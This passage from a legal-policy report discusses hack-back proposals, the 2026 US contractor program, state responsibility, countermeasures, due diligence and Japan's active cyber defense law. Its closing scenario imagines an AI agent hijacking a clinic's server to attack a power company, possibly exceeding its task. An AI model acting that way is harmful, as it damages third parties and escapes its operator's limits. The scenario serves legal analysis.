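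Congress took no action on the bill. Graves introduced an identical one in June 2019, with 17 cosponsors instead of 9. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019), the new bill was unlikely to progress because none of its backers sat on the committee responsible for it. It never became law.

### US proposals and policy in 2025 and 2026

Some supporters of hack-back have since turned to letters of marque, the licenses that governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. *Modern-day privateers* (Combs, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed letters of marque against foreign scam operations. Senator Mike Lee introduced a broader bill in July 2026. According to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*, the president would identify the foreign people or groups responsible for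 attacks, and licensed hackers would keep a share of what they seized. That share would give them a financial reason to accept weak evidence that money belongs to a criminal.

The Trump administration took a different approach in the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which the president signed on August 12. It sets up a program for vetted companies to spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups. The companies work under contract to the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and officials must approve each operation in writing.

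Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) stresses that a company may act only with the government's express approval, so victims may not hack back on their own. A victim can give its evidence to a participating company, which can then propose an operation.

Under the memorandum, officials must assume that a foreign group isn't part of a government or wholly under its direction unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *expanding cyber capabilities against transnational crime* notes that the program can therefore target groups that receive some state support. The assumption makes it easier to approve an operation when the evidence is unclear, but if it is wrong, an American contractor could end up attacking a foreign government.

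A company must stop and report if it goes beyond what officials approved, for example by hitting an American's system. The memorandum doesn't list an innocent foreigner's system among its examples, but it requires a procedure to ensure operations target only criminal groups.

The legal basis is also uncertain. The program relies on the exemption for law enforcement, and Hardy (2026) notes in *Missed the Marque* that no court has tested whether the exemption covers a private company acting for the government. Cooley warns that participants could face lawsuits at home and prosecution in the countries where they break into servers. In mid-October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the government still hadn't settled how to pay or protect participants.

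### When a private group's conduct counts as a state's

Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, argued that the FBI's review of private plans under the 2017 bill could make the United States responsible for private hacking under international law. The argument is much stronger for the 2026 program, because the companies in it act on the government's behalf and under its control.

The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments rely on them heavily, although they aren't a treaty. A state is responsible for conduct that is legally its own and that breaks one of its international obligations. The conduct of its agencies always counts as its own. A private group's conduct counts if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, if it is exercising governmental powers that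 the state's law has given it, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

Lawyers disagree most about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for the group's conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. Funding, training and equipping the rebels was not enough. A UN war crimes tribunal later used a looser test of overall control over an organized armed group, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

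Under the court's test, a government that pays hackers and supplies their malware isn't automatically responsible for everything they do. Each operation needs its own evidence. If Yin's group worked only partly at the direction of Chinese ministries, as US prosecutors allege, China might be responsible for one of the group's intrusions but not for another that used the same server.

The conduct must also break an obligation. *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* (Banks, 2019) explains that a cyber operation violates the ban on intervention only if it is coercive, meaning it deprives another state of a free choice. Stealing documents may not meet this test. Governments disagree about whether less serious intrusions violate a separate rule that protects sovereignty.

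### Countermeasures and the cost of a mistake

A state can always respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as protests and many economic sanctions. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, such as disabling another government's server. It becomes lawful because the other state broke the law first, and its purpose must be to make that state comply rather than to punish it. A countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The victim state must normally give notice first, though the articles on state responsibility allow urgent measures without it.

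Countermeasures may target only the responsible state because that state's own violation excuses them. A tenant whose landlord breaks the lease may be able to withhold rent, but can't use the breach as a reason to stop paying somebody else. Likewise, a state that has done nothing wrong keeps all its rights against the victim state.

Banks writes that a state that responds against the wrong country commits a wrongful act, even if its judgment was reasonable. Being 90 percent sure doesn't excuse a government that turns out to be wrong. The country it targeted becomes the injured state and can demand reparation or take countermeasures of its own.

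This rule is harsh on a victim that has to act quickly, but the alternative would make an innocent country suffer for somebody else's mistake. Banks adds that if a victim waits for better evidence, its response may look like illegal punishment because the attack is over. He may overstate this problem, since a responsible state still owes reparation after the attack ends, and countermeasures can be a lawful way to press for it.

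### How much evidence a state needs

International law has no agreed standard of proof for these decisions. The test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial guide by a group of legal experts, is whether a state acted reasonably, given how reliable its information was and what was at stake. According to Banks, the experts thought that a graver violation generally calls for more confidence, because it permits a stronger response. But they thought that a state under devastating attack might act on less evidence than one facing a minor disruption.

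The action threshold, C / (B + C), shows how these two seemingly conflicting positions can both be right. Leaving bystanders aside, if a correct response does 100 units of good (B) and a mistaken one does 100 units of harm (C), the threshold is 50 percent. A stronger response that does 400 units of harm if mistaken raises it to 80 percent. If the attack is so urgent that stopping it also does 400 units of good, the threshold falls back to 50 percent. A government can use this reasoning to decide when to act, but it would still be responsible for a mistake.

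Governments also disagree about showing their evidence. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated", without explaining how. They also warned that an attack's origin in a country's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that country. In 2016 State Department lawyer Brian Egan set out the American position that each state judges the facts for itself and has no legal duty to reveal its evidence.

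Keeping evidence secret protects informants and surveillance methods, but it also prevents other countries from checking whether an accusation rests on a forged clue, such as the header in the Olympic Destroyer malware that pointed to North Korea. The *Tallinn Manual* experts saw the value of a duty to disclose evidence but found too little support for one in state practice.

### Whether a state must stop misuse of its networks

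A state may also have a duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that states have a general obligation not to knowingly allow their territory to be used against the rights of other states.

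Some governments, including Japan and the Netherlands, regard this as a binding duty in cyberspace. The United States and Israel have not accepted that it is binding, and the UN experts listed a similar commitment only as a voluntary norm.

The dispute matters because due diligence would let a victim hold a state responsible without proving who was behind the attack. The victim would have to show that the state knew its networks were being used and failed to take steps it could reasonably have taken. This seems fair for a government that ignores detailed warnings about one server, but it would be unfair to a country that lacks the staff to investigate or has no practical way of finding every hijacked router. Even where the duty applies, the state is responsible for its failure to act, not for the whole attack, so the response has to be proportionate to that failure.

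### Japan's system for neutralizing servers

Japan's parliament passed active cyber defense legislation on May 16, 2025, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* (2025). Since October 1, 2026, the authorities have been able to enter a hostile server and neutralize it before an attack does damage. The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* and Jiji Press' *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* describe a process that goes roughly like this:

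1. The government learns of an attack or a threatened one, perhaps from a power company or railway.
2. Officials discuss whether to act, and the National Security Council meets if necessary.
3. An independent oversight commission, led by a former head of the Sapporo High Court, decides whether to give final permission.
4. The police enter the server and delete the malware or otherwise neutralize it. In grave national security cases they act jointly with the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military.

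Under the amended police law, officers can act only if they find traffic or programs that an attacker is using or that they suspect of such use. The need to act must also be urgent because serious harm to people or property could otherwise follow. If the server is abroad, they must consult the foreign minister first. They also need the commission's permission, but if there is no time to get it, they can act and notify the commission afterwards. The military needs an order from the prime minister, who can give one only for an especially organized and planned attack from abroad.

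None of this requires the police to identify the attacker, so the system is a defense triggered by behavior, with human review. That makes sense for deleting malware, since the server is dangerous whoever controls it. But the server may belong to another victim, and the police have less reason than its owner to worry about damaging it, so the commission's independence is valuable.

The government's powers to collect and act on communications data don't start until November 23, 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). These powers are controversial because they partly restrict the constitutional right to secrecy of communications, according to Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers*. The commission also oversees these powers.

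The commission's permission satisfies Japanese law but doesn't bind the country where the server is. Japan could ask that country for consent or, if it has strong enough evidence, justify the operation as a countermeasure. Otherwise, it might plead necessity. Under the International Law Commission's articles, necessity can excuse an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided the act doesn't seriously harm the other country's essential interests. Japan wouldn't have to prove that a state was behind the attack, but the conditions for necessity are much harder to meet than the urgency test in its police law.

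### An attack through three countries

Suppose someone in country A runs an AI agent. The agent takes over a clinic's server in country B and uses it to attack a power company in country C.

The power company can block the server's address and report the attack. If C has a law like the American one, the company can't legally enter the server. The 2017 bill would probably not have helped the company, because the clinic owns the server and would have a good argument that the server is an intermediary computer.

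C's government can do more, but its rights against A depend on who ran the agent. If A's intelligence agency ran it, A is probably responsible even if the agent went beyond its task, because a state is responsible for what its agencies do even when they exceed their orders. No international court has applied this rule to an AI agent. If a criminal gang ran it, or a company running a careless test, A isn't responsible for the attack unless A directed or controlled the operation. C can still ask A to find the operator and stop the agent.

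B has attacked nobody, even though C's logs show its address. If C wipes the clinic's server, it can't justify this to B by pointing out that A broke the law. C's options are roughly as follows:

| C's response | What C has to establish | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Block the server's address within C | The server is sending hostile traffic | Harm to others who share the address |
| Ask B to disconnect the server | Which server it is | B may be slow or refuse |
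| Enter the server under a law like Japan's | The server's role in the attack and an urgent danger | C's law gives it no rights against B |
| Take countermeasures against A | A's legal responsibility for the attack | C is liable if it is wrong |
| Take countermeasures against B | B knew and could have acted | Some governments deny that B had a duty |

Asking B first is usually the best choice. B can disconnect the server or consent to C disconnecting it, and neither requires knowing who ran the agent. If B could disconnect the server within an hour but ignores detailed warnings for a week, C has a reasonable case for countermeasures against B, at least on Japan's view of due diligence. On the American view, C would have to rely on protests and other lawful pressure unless it could show that B was involved in the attack or that the danger met the strict test of necessity.
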